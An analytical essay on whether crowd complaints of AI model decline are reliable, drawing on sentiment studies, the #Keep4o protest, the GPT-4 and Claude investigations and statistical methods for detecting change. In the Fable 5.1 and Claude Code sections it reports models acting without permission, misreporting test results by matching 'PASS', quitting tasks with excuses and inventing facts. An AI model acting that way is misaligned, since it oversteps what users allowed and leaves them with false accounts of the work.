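Nobody can rerun a model's launch on Reddit with the votes hidden, so we can't tell from Reddit how much of a verdict comes from copying. Salganik, Dodds and Watts ran a similar test with music in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). They built a website where 14,341 people, mostly teenagers and young adults from a site for teens, could listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked.

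Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers randomly assigned the rest to one of eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how many times earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every world began with the same songs and no downloads. If popularity depended only on the songs, the worlds should have ended up much alike.

In all eight worlds, popular songs were more popular and unpopular songs less popular than among visitors who chose without seeing the download counts. The songs that succeeded also differed between worlds by more than chance would explain. Both effects were stronger in a second version of the experiment, where the songs appeared in a list with the most downloaded at the top. The songs people had liked best without seeing any counts rarely did badly, and those they had liked least rarely did well, but almost any result was possible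 for the rest.

Because the researchers assigned people at random, the differences must come from seeing the counts. A follow-up experiment, *Leading the Herd Astray*, showed 12,207 people a false ranking in which the least popular songs appeared most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, though the very best songs eventually recovered.

A forum that puts the most upvoted posts at the top resembles the second, stronger version of the experiment. If there had been eight copies of Reddit when a mediocre model came out, users on some might well have decided that it was underrated, and users on others that it was a disgrace. They would probably have judged an excellent or useless model much the same way on all eight. By the same reasoning, a false rumour that a model has declined could sustain itself for some time.

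The comparison has limits. The visitors chose free songs, took part only once and couldn't discuss them. Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be stronger in real markets, and a detailed complaint is likely to be more persuasive than a download count. But AI users also keep gathering their own evidence. A programmer who gets working code from a model every day has good reason to ignore complaints that it is useless, while listeners have no similar test for a song. The experiment also measured what people chose, not whether they thought something had changed. A closer test would show some users a thread of complaints and others a neutral thread, then ask both groups to rate identical answers. Morabito and colleagues' experiment with misleading model descriptions suggests that the complaints would at least affect first impressions.

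### Reddit's mood around a release

Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, collected 668,063 posts from 20 Reddit forums about AI, written between October 2022 and December 2025. They took the posts that mentioned a single AI system or company and used a language model to label each one as positive, negative or neutral. On a sample of 150 posts, its labels agreed fairly well with those of three people. Of all the labelled posts, 38% were negative, 20% positive and 42% neutral.

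They then compared the posts from equal periods before and after each release. The figures are changes in percentage points.

| Release | Positive posts | Negative posts | What many of the new posts discussed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | +5.3 | −10.5 | Coding, and the wider release of the Claude Code tool |
| GPT-5 | −3.5 | +10.3 | The forced loss of GPT-4o, and worse performance |
| Grok 3 | +4.2 | +8.0 | Unmet promises, outages and Elon Musk's politics |
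| DeepSeek-R1 | −8.1 | +16.0 | Errors, downtime and censorship |

DeepSeek-R1 had the worst change of any release in the study, even though many people praised its technical ability and low price. They then couldn't use it because too many others were trying to at the same time. Claude 4's good reception owed a lot to Claude Code, which had previously had a waiting list. When OpenAI released GPT-5.1, complaints about losing GPT-4o subsided, which Rahimzadeh and colleagues describe as a partial recovery with little enthusiasm. After GPT-4o launched in 2024, the share of posts about unmet expectations rose by 19.4 points, largely because OpenAI had demonstrated voice and video features that most users couldn't yet try.

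Overall sentiment can also change because new people join the discussion, even if nobody changes their mind. Posts about DeepSeek-R1 grew from 119 before its release to 2,253 afterwards, so most of the later posts probably came from new people. Suppose 100 enthusiasts each post about a model before launch, and 20 of the posts are negative. After launch, they post the same opinions again, and 1,900 newcomers each post once, with 40% of their posts negative. The negative share rises from 20% before launch to 39% after.

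The long-term trends are even harder to interpret as a measure of quality. The share of posts about OpenAI that were negative rose from 27% in late 2022 to 46% in late 2025. ChatGPT went from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in that time, and hardly anyone would want to go back. For Anthropic, the negative share fell from 49% to 27% over roughly the last two years of the study. Both companies' models improved enormously, but sentiment moved in opposite directions. How people feel about using a model depends on price, limits, trust and what they have come to expect.

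Dai and colleagues found a similar change in expectations in help requests on the ChatGPT forum. In January 2023, 61% of these posts asked how to use ChatGPT or sought guidance, and 17% said it wasn't working as expected. By November 2025, the figures were 26% and 32%.

Posts expressing frustration or hatred about product updates rose from 2.4% of the forum to 7.8% over the same period. The rise isn't statistically significant after the study's strict correction for testing 86 topics, so chance could explain part of it. It also may not mean that more people thought the model was getting worse. Posts about a recent drop in quality made up 3.9% of the forum in November 2023 and 5.0% two years later, and the fitted trend between those dates is nearly flat. An update can make people angry by removing something they liked, even if it doesn't make the answers worse.

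### Losing GPT-4o

The #Keep4o protest is the clearest example. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. The protest began within hours, and OpenAI brought the model back within days. In February 2026, OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT with about two weeks' notice, and the protest grew larger than before.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts on X from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a friend or companion, about 13% described depending on it for work or other practical purposes, and some did both. One person wrote, "I don't care if your new model is smarter." Better benchmark scores for GPT-5 would not weaken that complaint, because the writer already accepts that the new model may be smarter.

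Others complained about performance, saying that GPT-5 was less creative and disrupted ways of working they had developed over months. Many objected to having no say. Among the 31 posts that used words such as "forced", about half appealed to users' rights, compared with 15% of posts that said little or nothing about losing a choice. The group is small, but the difference suggests that removing a model can cause a dispute that a better replacement won't settle.

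The 1,482 posts came from only 381 accounts. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026, but these came from only 6,270 accounts, an average of nearly ten each, compared with about 1.5 per person on the ChatGPT forum. The number of posts is therefore better evidence of how strongly these people felt than of how many there were.

About 40% of the posts clear enough to classify gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o. Of the posts that did, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its answers, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an equal replacement. A post could count under two of these headings. Attachment and performance are hard to separate, because for someone who talks to a model every evening, a warm and familiar manner is part of how well it performs.

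Many protesters said the newer models had lost their empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested this by running 14 scripted conversations, on subjects such as grief, panic attacks and loneliness, five times each with GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. An AI judge scored the replies. The average empathy scores were 8.73, 8.80 and 8.83 out of 10, too close to tell apart. However, GPT-5-mini scored higher than GPT-4o at recognising a crisis (9.20 against 8.41) and lower at avoiding unsafe advice (9.28 against 9.70).

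Keeman and Keeman conclude that users had mistaken a change in safety behaviour for a loss of empathy. This goes further than their evidence. They didn't test the full GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o, and all three models scored so near the top of the scale that the scale may have missed differences people could feel. The scripted conversations also lacked the shared history that protesters said they had lost. The test makes it less likely that the newer models had become generally unsympathetic, but it can't show that the people who found them cold were wrong.

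In the week after GPT-5's launch, the ChatGPT forum received about 700 posts a day, up from the usual 125. Dai and colleagues estimate that at least 30% of the complaints about GPT-5 that week involved emotional support or attachment. By OpenAI's count, companionship and social or emotional matters make up only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages. A community's anger therefore reflects what its members care about most, which can be a small part of what they use the model for.

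### Claude Fable 5.1, from launch scores to verdict

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026. It did slightly better than the company's earlier models on most benchmarks and slightly worse on some. On Epoch AI's index, it was level with Fable 5. Reviewers at Every, who had early access, were more enthusiastic. They found its explanations easier to follow and its writing less obviously AI-generated, though it still routinely exceeded the word counts they asked for.

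Programmers on the forum Hacker News spent the next two days complaining. The AI Downside's *‘Absolutely Horrendous’* (2026) takes its title from a user who said the model kept acting without permission and answered two yes-or-no questions with five paragraphs. The same user guessed that they must be having a bad day, but the headline doesn't include that remark.

Another user called the model "nerfed", partly because Anthropic had removed the display of its reasoning. That hurts people who used the display to check their prompts, but it doesn't mean the model reasons less well. A third pointed out that Anthropic had promised costs about 25% lower, while the testing company Artificial Analysis had measured a rise of about 15% per task. Both figures can be right if each token costs 25% less on average but the model uses about 50% more tokens per task.

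Over the following days, reactions on X were mostly favourable. People liked Fable 5.1's clearer writing and its ability to simplify code, but several complained about how many tokens it used. By then OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, so many users were comparing Fable 5.1 with Astra instead of Fable 5. Someone could find it better than Fable 5 but not better than Astra.

Readers of Hacker News and readers of X could therefore have reached opposite verdicts. The AI Downside also quotes defenders of the model and notes that launch-week threads overrepresent annoyed people. But its stated purpose is to document AI's downsides, so it was likely to give the complaints more room.

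### What crowds can notice first

A million people who each give a model 20 tasks a week give it 20 million tasks, covering more languages, professions and odd combinations of software than any tester would think of. Suppose a fault spoils one task in 10,000. A benchmark with 500 tasks has about a 5% chance of revealing it, while users will encounter it about 2,000 times a week.

A small decline can also cause a large rise in complaints. In the earlier example, a five-point drop in the success rate tripled the number of people having a very bad week. If posting habits stay the same, complaints will triple too. A sudden rise in complaints is therefore a good reason to investigate, even though it can't show whether there is a decline or how large it is. Users' complaints about Claude's coding tool in spring 2026 turned out to have real causes.

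Dai and colleagues tested whether monitoring a forum could have given an early warning about emotional use of ChatGPT. Posts about using it for therapy and about attachment to it both began to rise soon after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. The researchers built a system that processes posts in date order and raises an alert when a topic grows by more than chance would explain. It would have raised an alert about therapy on 29 October 2024, six months before the flattering GPT-4o update drew wide attention to the subject.

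The researchers chose to track therapy as a topic with hindsight, and a version of their system that had learned its topics only from the forum's first 16 weeks would never have raised the alert. OpenAI had also named emotional reliance as a possible risk in August 2024. Still, a mathematics or coding benchmark would not have revealed that people were using ChatGPT as a therapist. Users were already writing about it on the forum, so nobody had to predict it.

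Some complaints are useful even if only one person makes them. In the week of the Fable 5.1 launch, someone started a Hacker News thread asking whether Claude Opus had got worse or it was "just me". A title like that invites agreement, so the number of people who agreed is poor evidence. But one reply described a specific fault. After running a set of software tests, the model searched the results for "PASS" and so missed four tests that had failed. The user thought this had started with Opus 4.8. Anyone with access to an older version can check this by giving both models the same failing tests.

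## Complaints of decline that were investigated

Anyone with access to both versions can check a complaint as specific as the one about the four failed tests. Vaguer complaints that a model has got worse are harder to check, and researchers or the company have usually had to look for a cause. The first well-known attempt was about GPT-4.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

By July 2023, many enthusiasts were convinced that GPT-4 had got worse since its release in March. A widely read post claimed that OpenAI had lowered the model's quality to save money. OpenAI denied it, and some users called the denial gaslighting. In *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren’t convinced*, Willison thought people were probably just noticing more flaws as the novelty wore off, but he criticised OpenAI for changing the model without release notes.

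*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) seemed to confirm users' complaints. It compared two versions of GPT-4, dated March and June, that OpenAI offered to developers. One test was to identify whether numbers such as 17,077 are prime, meaning divisible only by 1 and themselves. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reports that the March version answered 97.6% of 500 questions correctly and the June version 2.4%.

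That second score is suspicious, because random guessing would get about 50%. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime. A program that always answered "prime" would score 100% on such a test and one that always answered "composite" (non-prime) would score 0%, though neither could recognise a prime. When they tested 500 composite numbers, the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". In their view, GPT-4's default answer had changed, but it had never been able to do the task.

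Chen and colleagues then revised their paper and added 500 composite numbers of their own. These are the shares of correct answers.

| Numbers | March version | June version |
|---|---|---|
| Primes | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| Composites | 70.4% | 99.8% |
| All | 84.0% | 51.1% |

A test with only composites would have shown GPT-4 improving from 70% to nearly 100%. The revised figures confirm that the June version called almost everything composite. But the March version scored 84%, so it was doing more than guessing. The two teams probably disagree about the March version because they used different composites. Chen and colleagues picked theirs at random, so more than half would have been even and about 95% would have had a factor below 30. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with factors that small, to prevent shortcuts. The March version could apparently recognize composites only when they had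 a small factor.

The biggest change was that the June version stopped showing its working. The prompt included an instruction to think step by step, but the average answer shrank from 638 characters in March to about four in June, roughly the length of "[No]". Without that instruction, the March version scored only 59.6%, so most of its advantage over the June version came from following the instruction.

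The revision also changed the interpretation of a result about code. On 50 easy programming problems, the share of answers that passed a website's automatic tests fell from 52% to 10%. Although the prompt asked for only code, the June version had started putting formatting marks around it, which stopped it from running. Once the researchers removed the extra text, 70% of the June answers passed.

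Users were right that GPT-4 had changed and that some prompts no longer worked. Software that ran GPT-4's code directly would have broken in June, and Narayanan and Kapoor note that it is little comfort to the developer that the model still has the ability. On 20 July, OpenAI acknowledged that performance on some tasks might get worse even though most of its measures had improved. But the study didn't show a general decline, since GPT-4 did better on some other tests, and it offered no evidence that OpenAI was cutting costs. It also compared two versions with different dates in their names, so it couldn't show that OpenAI had secretly altered either one.

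### Claude in August 2024

A year later, a Reddit post claimed that Claude "absolutely got dumbed down recently". The writer said that Claude forgot tasks quickly and struggled with basic coding, and that too many people agreed for the decline to be imaginary. The Decoder's *Users claim Claude AI is getting dumber, Anthropic says it's not* (2024) quotes Anthropic's Alex Albert, who replied that an investigation had found no widespread problems and that the company hadn't changed the Claude 3.5 Sonnet model or its "inference pipeline". Anthropic also began publishing its system prompts.

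Albert's statement covered less than the complaint. The writer suspected that the web version of Claude had got worse, and that version also depends on a system prompt and on how the app handles long conversations. Neither side published a before-and-after test, so we don't know whether anything had got worse. Anthropic's failure to find a problem is weak evidence that there wasn't one, because its tests missed real faults in 2025 and 2026.

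### Three bugs in summer 2025

In early August 2025, users again reported that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic found it hard to distinguish these reports from the usual complaints and began investigating only in late August, when the reports became more frequent. It eventually found three separate bugs in the systems that run its models.

The first was the routing error mentioned earlier. From 5 August, Anthropic's software sent some short Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for very long ones. This affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests among its servers made the problem much worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

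The second bug began on 25 August and came from a faulty setting on some servers. It sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer might include a Thai or Chinese word, or code might contain an obvious error.

The third bug affected the step that picks out the most probable next tokens. Anthropic used a fast, approximate method for this, and a fault in the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, sometimes made the method return completely wrong results. This happened only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Turning on debugging tools could also change the bug's behaviour. Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Haiku 3.5 and suspected that it affected some requests to two other models.

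Anthropic hasn't published the share of requests that the second and third bugs affected, so there is no overall figure. For the routing error, the share affected depends on whether one counts requests or users. Anthropic wrote in *Model output quality* (2025), a notice from 9 September, that the bug had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. Yet about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Both figures can be right, because if each message has a 0.8% chance of going astray, someone who sends 45 messages has about a 30% chance of being affected at least once. In practice the bad answers were less evenly spread, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server.

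Anthropic's benchmarks didn't detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them to that day's server change.

Users were right that quality had fallen, and their reports helped Anthropic find the bugs. Nothing published shows that Anthropic was deliberately serving worse answers at busy times, and a stray Thai word is much easier to explain as a bug than as a way to save money. The suspicion was understandable, though, because a change in how Anthropic handled traffic did make the most serious bug worse.

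### The Claude Code complaints of spring 2026

Claude Code is Anthropic's programming harness, which lets Claude read and edit files and run commands, often for long periods without help. In early 2026, users complained on GitHub, X and Reddit that it gave up on tasks, contradicted itself and used more tokens for worse work. According to VentureBeat (2026), some called this "AI shrinkflation", meaning the same price for a weaker product.

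Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the AI group at the chip company AMD, posted the most detailed complaint on GitHub on 2 April. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* quotes Laurenzo as saying that Claude could no longer "be trusted to perform complex engineering". Claude wrote the post's analysis of 6,852 session files from the programmer Ben Vanik, which covered 234,760 tool calls (actions such as reading a file or running a command). The table uses figures from Vanik (2026), *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*.

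| Measure | 30 January–12 February | 13 February–7 March | 8–23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the model hadn't recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Visible self-corrections per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |
| Interruptions by the user per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

How often a model edits a file without reading it is far better evidence of decline than a week of bad results and a popular thread of complaints. Such edits are more likely to break something, and software can count them without relying on users' impressions.

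But Vanik also went from running one to three sessions at a time on two parts of a project in February to running five to ten or more across ten projects in March. New projects may have fewer files to read. Opus 4.6 also reached Claude Code only in February, so the first sessions must have used an older model.

One of the most quoted figures is weaker evidence of decline than it looks. Vanik wrote a script that caught phrases like "good stopping point" and made the model keep working. It caught 173 of them in the 17 days from 8 March and none before. But Vanik added each phrase after seeing the model use it to justify stopping. If the script didn't exist before the trouble began, it couldn't have caught anything earlier.

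The analysis also estimates how much the model reasoned. Claude Code began hiding the reasoning in March, but each block still carried a signature, a string whose length correlated with the length of the reasoning (0.97 where both were visible). The estimated median length of the reasoning fell from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 later that month, and was about 600 after 12 March, so most of the drop came before Claude Code began hiding the reasoning.

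Vanik also claims that Anthropic was rationing reasoning according to demand, on the grounds that the amount varied more by time of day than before. The median signature was 8.8 times as long in the best hour as in the worst, up from 2.6 times. But the two best hours contained only 63 of the more than 10,000 blocks of reasoning. Without those hours, the ratio is again about 2.6, so this part of the case is very weak.

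### Anthropic's first replies

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on GitHub and Hacker News that hiding the reasoning changed only what users saw. Cherny named two other changes that could have reduced how much the model reasoned. On 9 February, Opus 4.6 introduced adaptive thinking, which lets the model decide at each turn how long to reason. In early March, Anthropic lowered the default effort from high to medium. Cherny said that Claude Code had shown users a message about the lower default, and advised anyone who wanted more reasoning to raise the setting.

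Of the two changes, only adaptive thinking came early enough to explain the drop in late February. In the Hacker News discussion, the report's author objected that the sessions had run at maximum effort with adaptive thinking turned off. If that was true throughout, neither adaptive thinking nor the lower default effort explains the results. Another user didn't notice the lower default until the model's work "nosedived", and lost about a day fixing the damage.

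Later the same day, Cherny looked at five sessions from a different user, all run at high effort, and gave a different explanation. Cherny found that the model had made up facts, such as a version number and a list of software packages, on turns where it had done no reasoning, but had been correct on turns with deep reasoning. Cherny suspected that adaptive thinking sometimes allowed too little reasoning and suggested turning it off for the time being. One person reported that this made a huge difference, but the user who had supplied the sessions tried it and soon posted more failures.

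Anthropic's staff continued to deny the broader accusation. Cherny said the company had not secretly weakened Claude Code, and a colleague, Thariq Shihipar, said it doesn't degrade its models to cope with demand. But users already knew Anthropic was short of capacity. On 26 March, Shihipar had announced that subscribers would use up their allowances faster at busy times, and that about 7% would hit limits they wouldn't have hit before. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* also mentioned habituation, the theory that people were getting used to the model and noticing more of its flaws.

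### The postmortem of 23 April

On 23 April, Anthropic published a postmortem that traced the complaints to three changes in Claude Code and two related products.

| In effect | Change | Anthropic's reason | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March–7 April | Lower default effort, from high to medium | Long waits made the program look frozen | Users found the model less intelligent |
| 26 March–10 April | Deleting old reasoning from sessions left idle for over an hour | To make it quicker and cheaper to resume them | A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn |
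| 16–20 April | An instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words, and final answers to 100 unless more was needed | Opus 4.7 wrote too much | A 3% drop on one evaluation |

The second change was meant to delete Claude Code's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away. Because of a bug, Claude Code instead kept only the latest block of reasoning for the rest of the session. The model still had a record of its edits but often not of the reasons for them, so it repeated itself and made strange choices. The deletions also stopped Anthropic's servers from reusing work they had already done on the conversation, and the company thinks this is why some people's allowances ran out so fast. The bug arrived on the same day as the new limits for busy periods, so either could have explained why someone ran out early.

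Anthropic's tests had shown that lower effort gave slightly worse results and much shorter waits. The company thought the trade was worthwhile, but later called it "the wrong tradeoff". After the first complaints, Claude Code displayed the effort setting more prominently, but most people left it on medium.

The deletion bug got past code reviews, several kinds of automated test and the staff who used Claude Code in their own work. It affected only sessions that had been left idle. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder for Anthropic to reproduce, one of them by hiding it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic calls idle sessions a "corner case", but they may be common among heavy users. Willison had 11 open when the postmortem appeared, and estimated that he spent more time in such sessions than in new ones. After finding the bug, Anthropic tested whether Claude could have caught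 it by reviewing the code. Opus 4.7 found it when given all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 didn't.

Several weeks of testing the length limit showed no sign of harm. Anthropic ran a wider set of evaluations only during the investigation, when it also removed lines from the system prompt to see what each one did. One evaluation showed the 3% drop, for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic doesn't give a margin of error, and enough evaluations will show a drop somewhere by chance, though a similar drop in two models makes chance a less likely explanation. Such a small effect is easy to miss. If a model succeeds at 80% of tasks, a three-point drop reaches two standard errors only after about 1,400 attempts with each prompt.

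After the 2025 bugs, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous checks on the systems that serve its users. Those checks would have had trouble catching the new faults, because they were in the harness rather than the servers or the weights. Anthropic has now promised to have more of its staff use the public version of Claude Code and to test every change to the system prompt on a broad set of evaluations.

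### What the postmortem explains

Users were right that Claude Code had got worse. Willison, who had doubted the complaints about GPT-4, wrote that those about Claude Code were "grounded in real problems". *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame, and that some users felt "gaslit".

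But the postmortem doesn't confirm everything in Laurenzo's complaint. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) finds that the symptoms in the complaint "align closely" with the three causes, but the dates don't. Vanik's logs end on 1 April, two weeks before the length limit and less than a week after the deletion bug appeared. Files read per edit had already fallen from 6.3 in the first week of February to 2.8 in the third, before any of the three changes. If Vanik really was using maximum effort, the lower default made no difference to those sessions. Adaptive thinking, the new model and the new projects might explain the earlier fall, but the postmortem doesn't cover it.

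It also doesn't mention the turns without reasoning that Cherny had found. *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), an unsigned blog post, suggests that the deletion bug could have caused them, since a turn whose reasoning was deleted might look the same from outside as one that never had any. This is possible because the bug was active at the time, but Anthropic hasn't said whether it was the cause.

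Some complaints came from outside the affected products. Anthropic says that the three changes didn't affect developers who used the API directly, but one person on Hacker News who had used Claude since December through a different harness, which had hardly changed, found it "unusable" over the previous month. Another saw the same bad habits in Microsoft's Copilot. Two anecdotes aren't enough to establish whether something else was wrong or these users were mistaken about the decline.

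The complaints were loudest between 10 and 16 April, when, by Anthropic's dates, none of the three changes at fault was in effect. Screenshots of Laurenzo's post went viral that week, as did a benchmark retest that seemed to show a collapse. People may have been describing the previous month, or still using an older version of the software. Some may also have stayed on medium effort. According to VentureBeat, the public list of changes for 7 April listed high effort as restored for companies and API users but didn't mention individual subscribers.

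Some of the outside evidence was also poor. Nolan cites tests by the security company Veracode as a sign that Claude's code had got worse, but the results had hardly changed. Opus 4.7 introduced a security flaw in 52% of tasks, compared with 51% for the much older Opus 4.1. Dave Kennedy, who runs another security company, said his team had measured a 47% drop in code quality, but Nolan doesn't explain how.

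Whether Anthropic degraded Claude Code on purpose depends partly on what that means. Anthropic writes that it never intentionally degrades its models, and nothing published suggests that it altered the weights or secretly swapped in a weaker model. But when it lowered the default effort, it knowingly accepted slightly worse work in return for shorter waits. All three changes were also meant to make the model process or write less, which saves computing power as well as time, and Anthropic told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure. Its stated reasons may well be the real ones, but a company trying to save money could have made the same changes, so outsiders can't check.

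### Why these cases don't show how often users are right

Users were largely right in 2025 and 2026 and partly right in 2023, and nobody knows whether they were right in 2024. These four complaints were among the loudest of the past few years. Complaints tend to grow loud when a fault lasts for weeks or affects many people, so the cases that people investigate probably involve real faults more often than complaints of decline in general. Nobody keeps a list of the smaller waves that faded. The Decoder mentions one about Claude in April 2024, which Anthropic also denied and which ended with some users saying that performance was back to normal.

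Suppose there have been 100 waves of complaints, 20 of them about real declines. If someone thoroughly investigates half of the real declines and one in twenty of the false alarms, they will have investigated 10 real declines and 4 false alarms. Users would appear to be right 71% of the time, when the true figure is 20%. If the investigators also miss half of the real declines they investigate, users would appear to be right only 36% of the time.

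In three of the four cases, the company that users were complaining about did the investigating. Only Anthropic could see its server records and unreleased code, so outsiders could not find the routing error or the deletion bug themselves. A company has reason to publish a long postmortem when it has found and fixed a fault, but when it finds nothing, users may get only a short reply that doesn't say what it checked, as happened in August 2024.

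## How to tell whether a model has changed

Users can test a system before and after a suspected change, even though they can't inspect the company's servers. They need more tests to detect a smaller drop in quality.

### How many tasks it takes

Suppose a model used to succeed at 80% of someone's tasks and now succeeds at 70%. A test can raise a false alarm when nothing has changed, or miss a drop that really happened. By convention, researchers accept a 5% chance of a false alarm (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of catching a real drop of the size they care about (the power). The number of tasks needed in each period is then

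n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates before and after the change. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. Detecting a drop from 80% to 70% takes about 290 tasks before the change and 290 after. Detecting a drop from 80% to 77% takes about 2,900 each, because the formula divides by the square of the gap. With half as many tasks, a true three-point drop would equal about two standard errors, so chance would push the measured drop below that threshold about half the time.

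Someone who does 20 tasks a week would need more than 14 weeks both before and after the change to collect 290 tasks from each period. If they compared just one week with another, they could reliably detect only a drop as large as roughly 80% to 40%.

### Rerunning the same tasks

These numbers are for the case where the tasks differ between periods, so the later tasks might be harder. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compares this to two students who take exams from different years. A ten-point gap between them means more if both took the same exam.

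Suppose a user reruns 100 saved tasks. Fourteen that used to succeed now fail, and four that used to fail now succeed. The success rate dropped by ten points, but only 18 results changed. For repeated tasks, the bracket in the formula becomes the share of results that changed minus the square of the drop in the success rate, or 0.18 − 0.01 = 0.17. The user then needs about 133 tasks instead of 290.

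Running each task several times also helps, because it averages out random variation in the model's answers. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example in which two models answer the same 198 questions. The smallest gap between their scores that the test can reliably detect is 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 points with ten.

The most informative tasks are borderline ones, which the model passes only some of the time. Suppose a model always passes 60 of 100 tasks and passes the other 40 half the time, for an overall rate of 80%. If it now passes those 40 only a quarter of the time, the overall rate falls to 70%. About 55 runs of borderline tasks before the change and 55 after would be enough to detect this. But testing only borderline tasks would not reveal that the model had started to fail an easy one.

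Saving only impressive successes makes a model seem to get worse when it hasn't changed. If a model succeeds 80% of the time on every task and a user saves 50 tasks that went well, the saved results score 100%, but a rerun will score about 80%. The user can avoid this by choosing the tasks first and then running all of them again to get a baseline.

Even large tests are noisy. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several coding agents ten times each on the same 500 programming tasks. With identical settings, an agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. If scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points from run to run, detecting a two-point change takes about nine full runs before the change and nine after.

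Bjarnason and colleagues found that scores still varied when they lowered the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens, to zero. One model's average score also fell from 31.4% to 20.4%, so a tester would have been measuring a worse system without getting a steadier result.

### The BridgeBench retest

On 12 April 2026, during the row over Claude Code, the company BridgeMind posted that "CLAUDE OPUS 4.6 IS NERFED". The model's score on BridgeBench, BridgeMind's hallucination benchmark, had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%, and its rank from second to tenth. *Viral BridgeBench Post Claims Claude Opus 4.6 Was ‘Nerfed’* (Okoth, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Paul Calcraft, who replied that it was "incredibly bad science". The earlier score came from six tasks and the later one from 30.

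On the six tasks that both runs shared, the score fell from 87.6% to 85.4%, according to Calcraft. If every task counts equally, the 24 new tasks averaged about 64%, so most of the apparent decline came from adding harder tasks. The remaining 2.2-point drop could come from a 13-point drop on a single task, which fits Calcraft's remark that one fabrication caused most of it. BridgeMind had not repeated the runs, so that fabrication could easily be chance. Neither Okoth nor VentureBeat explains why the six tasks averaged 87.6% in a run whose published score was 83.3%, but the two figures may use different scoring.

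The samples were also far too small. If each task were scored pass or fail, the standard error of the difference between the two published scores would be about 17 points, more than the 15-point drop. Detecting a real fall from 83.3% to 68.3% would take about 124 tasks in each period, or fewer if both runs used the same tasks.

A fair comparison would have used the same tasks, harness and effort setting both times, with several runs of each task. BridgeMind couldn't run the 24 new tasks on the previous week's system, but it could have rerun the original six many times. It could also have tested a control, such as an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) running on its own computers. The weights and software of such a model stay the same unless the tester changes them. If the control's score had also dropped by 15 points on the larger set, the change in tasks would have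 explained both drops.

None of this shows that Opus 4.6 was unchanged. A decline of a few points would have been invisible in either run.

### Why a falling arena rating doesn't show a decline

Arena ratings can't settle whether a model has changed either. Only the differences between ratings are meaningful, so a leaderboard has to fix the scale. Suppose it sets the average at 1500 and lists three models at 1450, 1500 and 1550. If a new model is 200 points better than the best of them, the leaderboard has to lower every rating by 62.5 points to bring the average back to 1500, although the three older models answer exactly as before. Fixing the scale to one reference model avoids this, but then any change in that model shifts all the other ratings.

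A rating can also hide a real decline. If 90% of a model's votes date from before a fault, a 50-point drop in its current performance lowers the combined rating by only about five points. A better test would compare the model's win rates against one unchanged opponent in two periods. Detecting a fall from 50% to 45% would take nearly 1,600 votes in each period.

### Tracking log probabilities

Much cheaper methods can detect a change without scoring any answers. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) uses the probabilities that a model computes for its next token. Some APIs report the logarithms of these probabilities, called logprobs, for the 5 to 20 most probable tokens.

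1. Send the prompt "x" and ask for a single token of output.
2. Record the logprobs that come back. They vary slightly between identical requests, so repeat the request several times.
3. Do the same in a later period.
4. Average each token's logprob within each period. If a token is missing from one response, use the lowest logprob in that response.
5. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, then average these differences to get a single number, *S*.

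Suppose three tokens have average logprobs of −0.50, −1.20 and −3.00 in the first period and −0.56, −1.11 and −3.15 in the second. The absolute differences are 0.06, 0.09 and 0.15, so their average, *S*, is 0.10. The probability of the most likely token fell from about 61% to 57%, a change nobody would notice by reading answers.

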